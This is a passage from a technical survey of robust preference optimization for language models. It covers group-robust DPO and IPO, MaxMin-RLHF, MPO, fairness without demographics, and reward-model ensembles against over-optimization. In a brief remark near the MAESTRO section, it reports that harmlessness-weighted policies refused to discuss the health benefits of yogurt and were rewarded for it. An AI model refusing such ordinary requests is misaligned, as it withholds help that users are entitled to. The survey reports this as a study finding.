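*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this objective to DPO and to a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, $\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. The squared loss sets a fixed target for the gap between winner and loser, so training does not keep widening it. The paper abbreviates its method as GRPO, but that name now usually refers to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled responses to one prompt.

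The method adds the group's name to the prompt, as in "Opinion of people in Egypt on", so the policy can learn a different answer for each group. The groups then compete only for the network's parameters, not for the answer. Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group objective to the loss on the comparisons because they prove that applying it to the later step of reward maximization leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A policy that receives the group's name can already do its best for each group in that step. A model trained this way must be given the user's group when it answers.

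Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset, so that large groups come up more often.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ the size of the group, and rescale all the weights.
3. Take a gradient step on that comparison, multiplied by $Nq_g/N_g$ with the new weight.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how rarely small groups are sampled, but it also makes their updates large and erratic, which loosens the convergence guarantee. After $T$ steps, the average of the policy's parameters has a worst-group loss within a constant times $\sqrt{N/(T\,N_{\min})}$ of the best possible, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of the data instead of 20%, reaching the same bound takes 20 times as many steps. Sampling the groups equally often would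 replace $N/N_{\min}$ with the number of groups, which is never larger. Ramesh and colleagues chose proportional sampling because it was the most numerically stable. The guarantee assumes a convex loss, as when training changes only the network's last layer, and covers only the loss on the training data.

Their synthetic experiments use two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, with results averaged over 20 runs. The baselines are DPO and IPO, each with and without importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. The researchers made the groups differ in size (20% and 80%), in difficulty, or in both. To vary the difficulty, they had one group compare very different responses and the other compare similar ones.

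In the main set-up, the robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss in all three cases. Importance sampling, which applies a fixed correction for group size, came close when the groups differed only in size, and in one variant it matched the robust version of IPO exactly. It was identical to plain training when the groups differed only in difficulty. In some variants, the robust version of IPO overfitted. It lowered the worst-group loss on validation data but chose worse responses than plain IPO, as measured by the true reward.

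The researchers tested the method on real opinions using the small model Gemma 2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They took 309 questions answered in China, 376 in India, 570 in Egypt, 572 in Nigeria and 712 in Japan. The winning response was the most popular option in that country, and the losing response was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst country than plain IPO, with both accuracies around 70–75%. The robust version raised the weights of the two countries that the model had handled worst before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so importance sampling would have reduced its weight.

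This evidence is encouraging but thin. The test set was a tenth of the data, with 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan, so one question moves a country's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. The real-data experiment also has no importance-sampling baseline.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure maximum can be too conservative, and they propose a compromise that gives group $g$ a weight of $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi q_g$, where the developer fixes $\mu_g$ and the adversary chooses $q_g$. The parameter $\chi$ works as a radius for the set of groups, with the adversary's influence rising from none at 0 to full control at 1.

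### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) kept the separate reward model but trained one for each group. They justified this with a theorem about how a single reward model affects minorities.

Suppose that 90% of group A and 20% of group B prefer response 1, and that B supplies 20% of the comparisons. A single reward model fits the overall rate, $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.2=0.76$, which is 14 points from group A's rate and 56 from group B's. With two groups, the error for each is the other group's share of the comparisons times the difference between their rates.

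The rest of the proof carries this error over to the policy. Preference probabilities change only gradually with the reward's parameters, so a large error in the probabilities implies a large error in the parameters. The reward determines the optimal policy, so the trained policy also differs from the one that would suit the group best, and the group loses reward. The theorem states that this loss is at least

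$$C\,\epsilon\,(1-a_u),$$

where $a_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $C$ depends on $\beta$ and other constants. The final step of the proof contains a slip. It inserts a lower bound on the error in the parameters where the formula calls for the square of that bound. The argument therefore supports only $\epsilon^2(1-a_u)^2$. For group B above, this factor is 0.31 instead of 0.56. The conclusion that small and distinctive groups lose most survives.

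Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward, but it does not show that using several rewards solves the problem. The theorem compares the trained policy with one made for group $u$ alone. If two groups want different responses to the same prompt, any shared policy, including the max-min policy, does worse for at least one of them than a policy made for that group alone.

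The method does not need group labels, provided that the data record which annotator made each comparison. (A later section covers groups that nobody has labeled.) It sorts annotators by expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

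For example, if one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a second gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster. With so few choices per person, many assignments would be wrong. The developer must also choose the number of clusters beforehand.

The policy step then computes each group's expected reward under the current policy and takes a PPO step on the reward of the group whose expected reward is lowest, minus the KL penalty. This amounts to the exponentiated update with an unlimited step size.

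The large experiment used Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following instructions such as choosing the response that a schoolchild could easily understand. Each training set included 60 annotators, 30 from each of two opposed groups. The clustering assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds, but real groups are seldom this cleanly opposed.

To show the effect of group sizes, the researchers trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the schoolchild group and a group that wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. With equal numbers, its accuracy was 66.8% for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42.0%. The results for the equal mixture also show that the groups agreed on many pairs, because a single reward model could not have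 averaged more than 50% if they had disagreed on every pair.

The next table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of the untrained model, judged by each group's standard. In the last column, the second group in each pair is the minority:

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for a schoolchild | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
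| Suitable only for a PhD student | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Very informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the ten-to-one models by 10 to 15 points for the minorities, but its reward models were trained on data from equal numbers of annotators. The fairer comparison is with the middle column, where five of the six gains are 3 points or less. The test had only 50 prompts, so each response counts for about 2 points. Most of the minorities' gain seems to come from balanced data rather than the max-min objective.

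### Rewards on different scales

Taking the minimum of several rewards assumes that they share a scale, but comparisons leave each reward's absolute level undetermined.

Suppose group A's rewards for responses 1 and 2 are 2 and 0, and group B's are 0 and 1. Without the KL penalty, a policy that gives response 1 with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p$ for A and $1-p$ for B. The smaller of the two is highest at $p=1/3$. If we subtract 3 from A's rewards, A's expected reward is lower than B's under every policy, so the best choice is $p=1$. If we subtract 3 from B's rewards instead, the best choice is $p=0$. An arbitrary constant can therefore determine which group the policy favors.

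Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, make this criticism of max-min training, and also object to its cost and its dependence on badly estimated rewards. Their remedy subtracts $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r_k/\beta}]$ from each group's reward $r_k$. By the exact solution for the optimal policy, what remains is $\beta\ln(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy that would be optimal for group $k$ alone. The KL penalty then combines with this term, and the max-min problem becomes

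$$\min_\pi\max_k\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

Each group now measures the policy against its own best policy, so constants cancel. If group A's best policy gives response 1 with probability 90% and group B's gives it with probability 20%, the solution gives it with probability 58%. The solution's divergence from each group's best policy is then 0.35.

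MPO (Mixing Preference Optimization) uses this solution. Developers train a separate policy for each group with DPO, then find the weights $\lambda_k$ by sampling responses from the reference policy. This avoids reinforcement learning, but all the policies must stay in memory.

The paper tests MPO with three qualities in place of groups of people, using Qwen 2.5-7B. One baseline, Reward Soups, merges the separately trained models with equal weights and has no adversary. The figures are win rates against the starting model, in percent:

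| | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| Reward Soups, β = 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MPO, β = 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| Reward Soups, β = 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPO, β = 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO has the highest minimum score at both settings, but at $\beta=0.1$ all three methods score below the starting model on helpfulness, and Reward Soups has a higher average than MPO (53.5 to 51.2). MaxMin-RLHF has the lowest minimum at both settings, but it used three public reward models, while the other two methods used policies that the researchers had trained for the task. The comparison therefore reflects the quality of those reward models as well as the objective.

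Scale can also matter in ordinary reinforcement learning. *GRPO*-style training normalizes each response's reward against the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this normalization has a structural limitation when different people's rewards follow different distributions.

### Noisy groups and excess loss

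DPO losses have no arbitrary constants, but the lowest achievable average loss differs between groups. It is 0.20 if a group's labelers split 95 to 5 on every pair. If they split 60 to 40, whether from carelessness or real disagreement, it is 0.67, barely below an untrained policy's 0.69.

With one group of each kind, the larger of the two losses can never fall below 0.67, so the worst-group objective is minimized once the divided group reaches that floor and the other group's loss is no higher. The policy can reach that minimum while learning almost nothing about the group whose preferences are nearly unanimous. The exponentiated update also keeps moving weight to the divided group, where hardly any improvement is possible.

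The usual remedy is to replace each group's loss with its excess over a baseline, $L_g(\theta)-L_g^{\text{base}}$, such as the loss of a model trained for that group alone. If the current losses are 0.45 for the unanimous group and 0.68 for the divided one, the plain objective emphasizes the divided group. With baselines of 0.20 and 0.67, the excess losses are 0.25 and 0.01, so the corrected objective emphasizes the unanimous group. DoReMi, a 2023 method for choosing the mixture of topics in pretraining data, applies the same correction by comparing a small model's loss on each topic with that of a reference model.

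The correction depends on an accurate baseline. If the baseline model has memorized a small group's comparisons, its training loss is near zero, which makes the group's excess look large. The same model may do badly on held-out data, and a baseline measured there is too high and hides real neglect of the group. A baseline also treats all disagreement within a group as unavoidable. If the 40% are a distinct population with consistent preferences, subtracting 0.67 means the objective no longer penalizes the model for ignoring them.

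### Small groups

A group with few comparisons has little influence on the pooled data, and its own reward estimate is uncertain. The standard error of a preference rate near 50% is about 9 percentage points with 30 comparisons, and 0.9 with 3,000. If the small group also has the lowest estimated reward, max-min training puts the most optimization pressure on the reward estimated from the least data.

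MaxMin-RLHF's main tests did not expose this problem, because the two groups were the same size when the method learned their rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeats that paper's smaller experiment, in which a majority wants positive movie reviews and a minority wants short ones, while varying the minority's share. It attributes MaxMin-RLHF's weakness with small minorities to inaccurate reward estimates. To address this, it uses the entire dataset to learn features that the groups share, and each group's own annotations only to learn what is particular to that group. This should help more when the groups have much in common, as the schoolchild and PhD groups did, than when a minority's preferences depend on features that the majority ignores.

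Sagawa and colleagues found that, in their bird experiment with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group but by only 1.0 point in the largest. To allow for small groups' larger loss on new data, they proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=1$, a group of 100 comparisons gets an extra 0.10 and one of 10,000 gets 0.01, so training fits the smaller group more closely. The adjustment does not make that group's labels more informative, so it can worsen the damage if many of them are wrong.

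Collecting more data addresses the cause directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a fixed feedback budget. It shows that maximizing average utility can leave some groups below their minimum requirements even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's, and that suitable weights on people's welfare can lead to an allocation that meets all of these requirements.

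### The same people in different groups

All of these methods take the list of groups as given, and the list can decide the outcome. Suppose that a product has four equally large sets of users: young and old people in countries X and Y. Three policies give them these utilities:

| | X, young | X, old | Y, young | Y, old | Average | Worst country | Worst age group | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
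| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.70** | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| Policy 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.58** |

For the same users with the same preferences, a company chooses policy 1 if it groups them by country, policy 2 if it groups them by age, and policy 3 if it groups them by both. Policy 1 serves old people badly, and policy 2 serves country Y badly.

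Splitting groups more finely can lower but never raise the worst-case utility of a given policy, because a group's average always lies between those of its parts. It also adds noise. If a developer randomly divides 1,000 comparisons into 20 groups of 50, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest group average will typically be about 0.13 above the overall mean. The adversary will give that group extra weight even though the groups have no real differences. Automatic clustering carries a similar risk if the clusters do not match real differences between users. In Jian and Yang's tests of TPO, reweighting clusters of text did little for the worst group on the Qwen model.

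Coarse groups leave the minorities within them unprotected. In the opinion-survey experiment, each country's most popular answer was always the preferred one, so the method protected Egypt's most common opinion but not Egyptians who disagreed with it.

Developers can also name overlapping groups, such as both countries and both age groups. The maximum over all four groups then selects policy 3 again. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses a different standard for overlapping groups, which is that each group should receive welfare comparable to what it would get from its own best feasible lottery (a fixed probability distribution over the options). If we allow only the three policies in the example, the best available averages are 0.80 for X, 0.70 for Y, 0.90 for the young and 0.65 for the old. The largest shortfall from these averages is 0.15 under policy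 1, 0.25 under policy 2 and 0.32 under policy 3, so this standard selects policy 1.

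## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Developers often have no list of groups. A chatbot's users rarely state their age or first language, and the law sometimes forbids a company to ask. An adversary can still search for badly served users, but it needs another rule for what counts as a group. The methods below differ mainly in that rule, and several find groups that do not consist of people.

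### How average training loses a minority

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a product whose developer keeps retraining it on data from its current users. In their model, group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round. A fraction $\nu(L_k)$ of them stay for the next round, and $b_k$ new ones join:

$$\lambda_k\;\leftarrow\;\lambda_k\,\nu(L_k)+b_k.$$

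Retention $\nu$ falls as the group's average loss $L_k$ rises. Users who leave stop supplying data, so the next model fits their group worse and more of its members leave.

In one of their examples, two groups want the answers −1 and 1. The developer gives everyone the same answer, and a user's loss $L$ is the squared distance from the answer they want. Each round, a fraction $e^{-L}$ of each group's users stay, and equal numbers of new users join both groups. Training on average loss picks the mean of the data. With equal groups the mean is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1, which looks fair and stable. But if chance raises the second group's share to 51%, the mean moves to 0.02, the second group's loss falls to 0.96, and the first group's rises to 1.04. After the next round the second group's share is 51.1%. While the imbalance is small, each round multiplies it by $3/e$, or about 1.10.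 The first group's share eventually shrinks toward zero.

The same thing happened in a simulated classification task where both groups started with high accuracy. With average training, one group's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds, but with a robust objective it stayed at about 80%.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

The robust objective needs only a lower limit on a group's share of the users, say 10%. The average loss of any group at least that large is no more than the average loss over the worst 10% of cases, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Lowering CVaR therefore lowers the limit on the average loss of every such group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

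Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-squared ball, which did better in their tests than other divergences. Its guarantee has a similar basis. To turn the whole dataset into the data of a group with a 10% share, the adversary has to multiply that group's weight by ten and remove everyone else. A large enough ball contains this shift for every group above the limit. (A later section converts shares into radii.)

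The guarantee can hold without helping the group that needs it. Suppose a minority supplies 100 of 1,000 comparisons, each with a loss of 0.8. Of the majority's 900 comparisons, 800 have a loss of 0.1 and 100 have a loss of 2.0, perhaps because the labels are wrong. The majority's average loss is 0.31, so the minority is worse served. But the worst 10% consists of the majority's 100 bad pairs, so a CVaR adversary gives the minority no weight. The bound works best when losses differ more between groups than within them. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can look just like a minority, and they leave open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

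They also tested their method on text autocompletion, using 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers each retyped ten tweets using autocomplete from one of the models, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated rounds. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while results for Standard American English got slightly worse. The method did not use the dialect labels, so in this case an adversary based only on losses helped a linguistic group. But the workers were only stand-ins for speakers of that dialect, because the researchers had assigned them their tweets.

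### Limiting the adversary to observable patterns

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex, yet regulators require them to lend fairly. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, designed a method for such cases. A second model reads the features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ of each example and gives it a score $f$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight is then

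$$\lambda_i=1+\frac{n\,f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The two models train in turn. The main model lowers the weighted loss, and the second model changes its scores to raise that loss. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so the second model cannot remove any example from the data.

The uncertainty set contains whatever weights the second model can produce, so the model's capacity limits the size of the set, as a radius would. A linear model might raise the weights of older people with high incomes, but it has to do so for everyone who fits the pattern, so it cannot pick out 50 scattered mistakes that have nothing else in common. A network large enough to memorize the dataset could pick them out, and individual examples could then be reweighted freely again. On Lahoti and colleagues' small datasets, a linear model worked best as the adversary.

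The table gives each method's AUC for the worst-served group by race or sex, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Only the method in the last row used group membership in training.

| | Income (Adult) | Law school (LSAC) | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-squared ball, original tuning | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
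| Chi-squared ball, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarial reweighting | **0.881** | **0.798** | 0.658 |
| Weighting by inverse group size | 0.876 | 0.772 | **0.679** |

Adversarial reweighting gains about a point over ordinary training on the income and law school data but loses 1.6 points on the reoffending data. The chi-squared ball does far worse than ordinary training on the law school and reoffending data, even with the better tuning. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that wrong labels in the reoffending data hurt both methods. They also found that a linear model could predict race from the other information with 90% accuracy on the income data and 94% on the law school data, but only 61% on the reoffending data. These accuracies fit the pattern of gains, though a model can also score well by always guessing the largest group.

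Label errors can still harm training when the adversary is limited. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random in the income data, performance fell about equally for both robust methods until the errors passed 20%, the minimum group size set for the chi-squared ball. Above 20%, the chi-squared ball did much worse than the adversary. The adversary also did not always pick out demographic groups. On the income data, it raised the weights of all the high earners, who make up 23% of the examples, including those the main model already classified correctly.

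With preference data, such an adversary could take the prompt and both responses as input. It might then give more weight to prompts in one dialect because the policy does badly on them. But if labelers rushed through long prompts, it might equally give more weight to their mistakes, because it could pick them out by prompt length.

### Groups defined by reward

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) used inferred groups in RLHF. They added a classifier to the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict rewards. The classifier sorts the policy's responses into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible. The policy then maximizes its average return minus $\beta_{\text{policy}}$ times the variance between the groups. They also weakened the KL penalty for responses that probably belong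 to the low-return group, so the policy can change more where it does badly.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. One comparison used Group DRO with the same kind of inferred groups. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against those of PPO with an ordinary KL penalty, and the table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

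| | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Full method without the adaptive KL penalty | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

If the Group DRO run used a fixed KL penalty, the middle row is the fairer comparison, and the variance penalty wins on two of the three tasks. Against plain DPO, the full method won on helpfulness and summaries but only tied on harmful prompts.

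A policy can lower a variance penalty by serving the better-off group worse, a drawback that a worst-group objective avoids. With two equally large groups, doing so improves the penalized objective whenever the gap in returns exceeds $1/\beta_{\text{policy}}$. That threshold is 100 at the paper's setting of $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 0.01$, but only 1 at $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 1$, where the method lost to PPO on harmful prompts and summaries.

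The low-return group is a set of responses, so two responses to the same prompt can fall into different groups. The low group may not contain the responses that serve users worst. Suppose a reward model scores the better and worse responses to one prompt 5 and 4, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the gap of 1, so the difference in scores between the two prompts is arbitrary. The classifier would still tend to put the second prompt's responses in the low group, however well the policy answered it.

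### Closeness to trusted responses

Much preference data now contains responses that language models wrote, and the distribution of these responses can differ from what people want. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses this by estimating how close each response is to a trusted "golden" distribution, which it approximates with responses that people preferred. For each source of data, a classifier estimates the probability $c$ that a response came from the golden distribution. The worst-case loss then gives more weight to responses that resemble the golden ones. This is meant to reduce over-pessimism by limiting the influence of large losses on text that no user would want.

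The standard formula for turning such a probability into a weight is $c/(1-c)$, which assumes equal numbers of examples from both sources. It gives a weight of 1 at $c=0.5$, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. According to the paper, the weights can grow without limit as $c$ approaches 1 and make training unstable.

This method protects people whose preferences are in the trusted data. It should handle errors better than a plain divergence ball if the bad responses look different from the trusted ones. But it may leave a minority worse off if their preferences are missing from the trusted data. Responses that suit this minority could look different from the trusted ones, and the method would then reduce their weight even when their loss is high. The classifier might also learn to recognize human writing style, which is easier to detect than human preferences.

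### The worst mixture of objectives

Developers can also describe users by what they want. In Lee, Cho and Park (2026), *Which Preferences to Train On?*, users state a trade-off in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Each objective has its own reward model, and the policy's reward is the weighted sum of their scores. Developers are uncertain which weights future users will ask for.

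As with labeled groups, an adversary with a free choice would jump from one worst case to the next. The method, MAESTRO, restricts it to Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over proportions with one positive parameter per objective. Low parameters concentrate on extreme requests, such as 100% helpful, and high equal ones concentrate on even mixtures. Each round has three steps:

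1. Draw mixtures for eight prompts, generate responses and score them against the rest of the batch.
2. Adjust the Dirichlet parameters so that low-scoring mixtures become more likely.
3. Draw new mixtures for 64 prompts and update the policy with PPO.

Scoring within the batch reduces the influence of objectives whose rewards happen to be large numbers.

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on three pairs of objectives and tested 11 mixtures of each. The first two pairs used BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, and the third used summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the weighted reward at the mixture that each method served worst, averaged over five runs:

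| | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summaries: concise and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **0.76** | **1.08** | −0.28 |
| Bone Soups (merges separately trained models) | 0.41 | 0.67 | **−0.18** |
| Panacea (one model, fixed distribution of mixtures) | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |

For the first pair, MAESTRO took about 9 GPU-hours to train, less than half as many as any baseline. On the summaries, where the two rewards barely conflict, it had no advantage at the worst mixture.

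The ablation is a better test of the adversary than the baselines, which differ from MAESTRO in many other ways. It keeps the training method but replaces the adversary with one of three fixed Dirichlet distributions. The adversary's advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and larger for humor and helpfulness. The distribution concentrated on even mixtures was the best fixed choice for the first pair and the worst for the second. A developer could probably get some of the adversary's benefit by tuning a fixed distribution for each pair, but using the adversary avoids that tuning.

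A policy can earn a low reward at some mixture of objectives even when no policy could do better. Suppose one response scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, and the only alternative scores the reverse. The best possible policy earns 2 at either extreme but only 0.5 at an even mixture. An adversary that looks for the lowest reward will keep choosing the even mixture, even after the policy can no longer improve there.

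The protected groups here are hypothetical users, and Lee and colleagues do not estimate how many real people want each mixture. Errors in the reward models can also make a policy appear to serve a group well when it does not. On the HH data, policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model rewarded those refusals.

### Difficulty groups in reasoning training

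Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort math problems into bins by the model's recent pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. Problems change bins as the model improves. One version of the method gives more weight to bins with a high average loss, using an exponential update like Group DRO's. Another leaves the bins' weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per problem, keeping the average at four.

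The baseline is GRPO with four attempts at every problem. All the runs started from Qwen3 base models and used the same 14,100 problems. The table gives pass@8 on the test benchmarks, in percent:

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.7 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| Reweighted problems | 55.7 | **63.7** | 67.6 |
| Reallocated attempts | **56.1** | 62.3 | **67.8** |

The paper's largest gain, 13.13%, is relative. It equals 7.4 percentage points and came from reweighting on the 4B model. Gains appeared at all three model sizes, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain them, although the researchers report each run at its best checkpoint. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with reweighting.

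Early in training, the adversary favored bins with higher pass rates, which Panaganti and colleagues call the learnable frontier, over problems that the model almost never solved. This is probably partly because GRPO measures rewards relative to the average for the same problem, so they always average zero. Before an update, a bin's measured loss therefore consists only of its KL penalty and doesn't directly measure how often the model fails.

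Giving a problem extra weight doesn't help when every attempt at it fails, because the relative rewards are all zero and stay zero when multiplied by a larger weight. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, four attempts all fail in 81% of cases. Making twelve attempts instead raises the chance of at least one success from 19% to 46%, so reallocating attempts can help with problems where reweighting usually cannot.

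The answer checker also changes the effect of labeling errors. Whereas a mislabeled pair in KLDPO gains weight, a problem with a wrong answer in the key usually falls in the lowest bin and contributes nothing. It does harm only when the model happens to produce that wrong answer, which GRPO then rewards. The groups in this method are sets of hard but solvable problems. The bins do not identify users whom the model serves badly in tone or dialect, because the checker scores only the final answer.

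## Treating the reward model as uncertain

Judgments of tone or helpfulness have no answer key, and the proxy reward may be wrong about responses unlike the ones in its training comparisons. An adversary that reweights the data cannot represent that error. Another family of methods leaves the data alone and gives the adversary a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, any of which might be the true one:

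$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The set may be a few separately trained reward models, a confidence region around the fitted reward, or every reward function with a given correlation to the proxy.

### Over-optimization

Over-optimization begins when further gains in proxy reward lower real quality. The exact solution for the optimal policy shows why this happens. If the proxy equals the true reward $r(x,y)$ plus an error $\delta(x,y)$, the policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ for the true reward and by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ for the error. An overestimate of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by 1.6 at $\beta=1$ and by 148 at $\beta=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the resulting loss of true reward and traces it to the error factor.

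The KL penalty does not make the proxy more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

More comparisons help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$, and a fraction $p$ of responses relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

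$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term applies because a policy close to the reference cannot be very selective. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about the others. Even at $p=1$, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. A KL budget much above $\ln(pM)$ therefore adds risk but little possible gain. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

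### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can prefer different responses. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation below one point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Researchers could not tell from held-out accuracy which model to trust, so they began using the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

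In 2023, Coste and co-authors proposed combining an ensemble's scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation. The lowest score means little if each model adds its own arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt, a problem that also affects max-min training over groups. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

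Taking the lowest score for each response is more pessimistic than the max-min objective above, because it lets the adversary switch reward models from one response to the next. Suppose that one model scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 1, and both give C 0.4. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, so C wins. But a policy that chooses A and B equally often earns 0.5 under either model, which beats C if the adversary must commit to one model. (The example ignores the KL penalty.)

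Ensembles did improve results. With the largest reward models, using a single model to pick the best of several summaries beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. Using the ensemble's lowest score did worse overall than the alternatives, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on summarization. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which does not require optimizing for the worst case.

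### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three of Coste and co-authors' rules from one problem. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response. The adversary replaces it with $Q$ and pays a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence:

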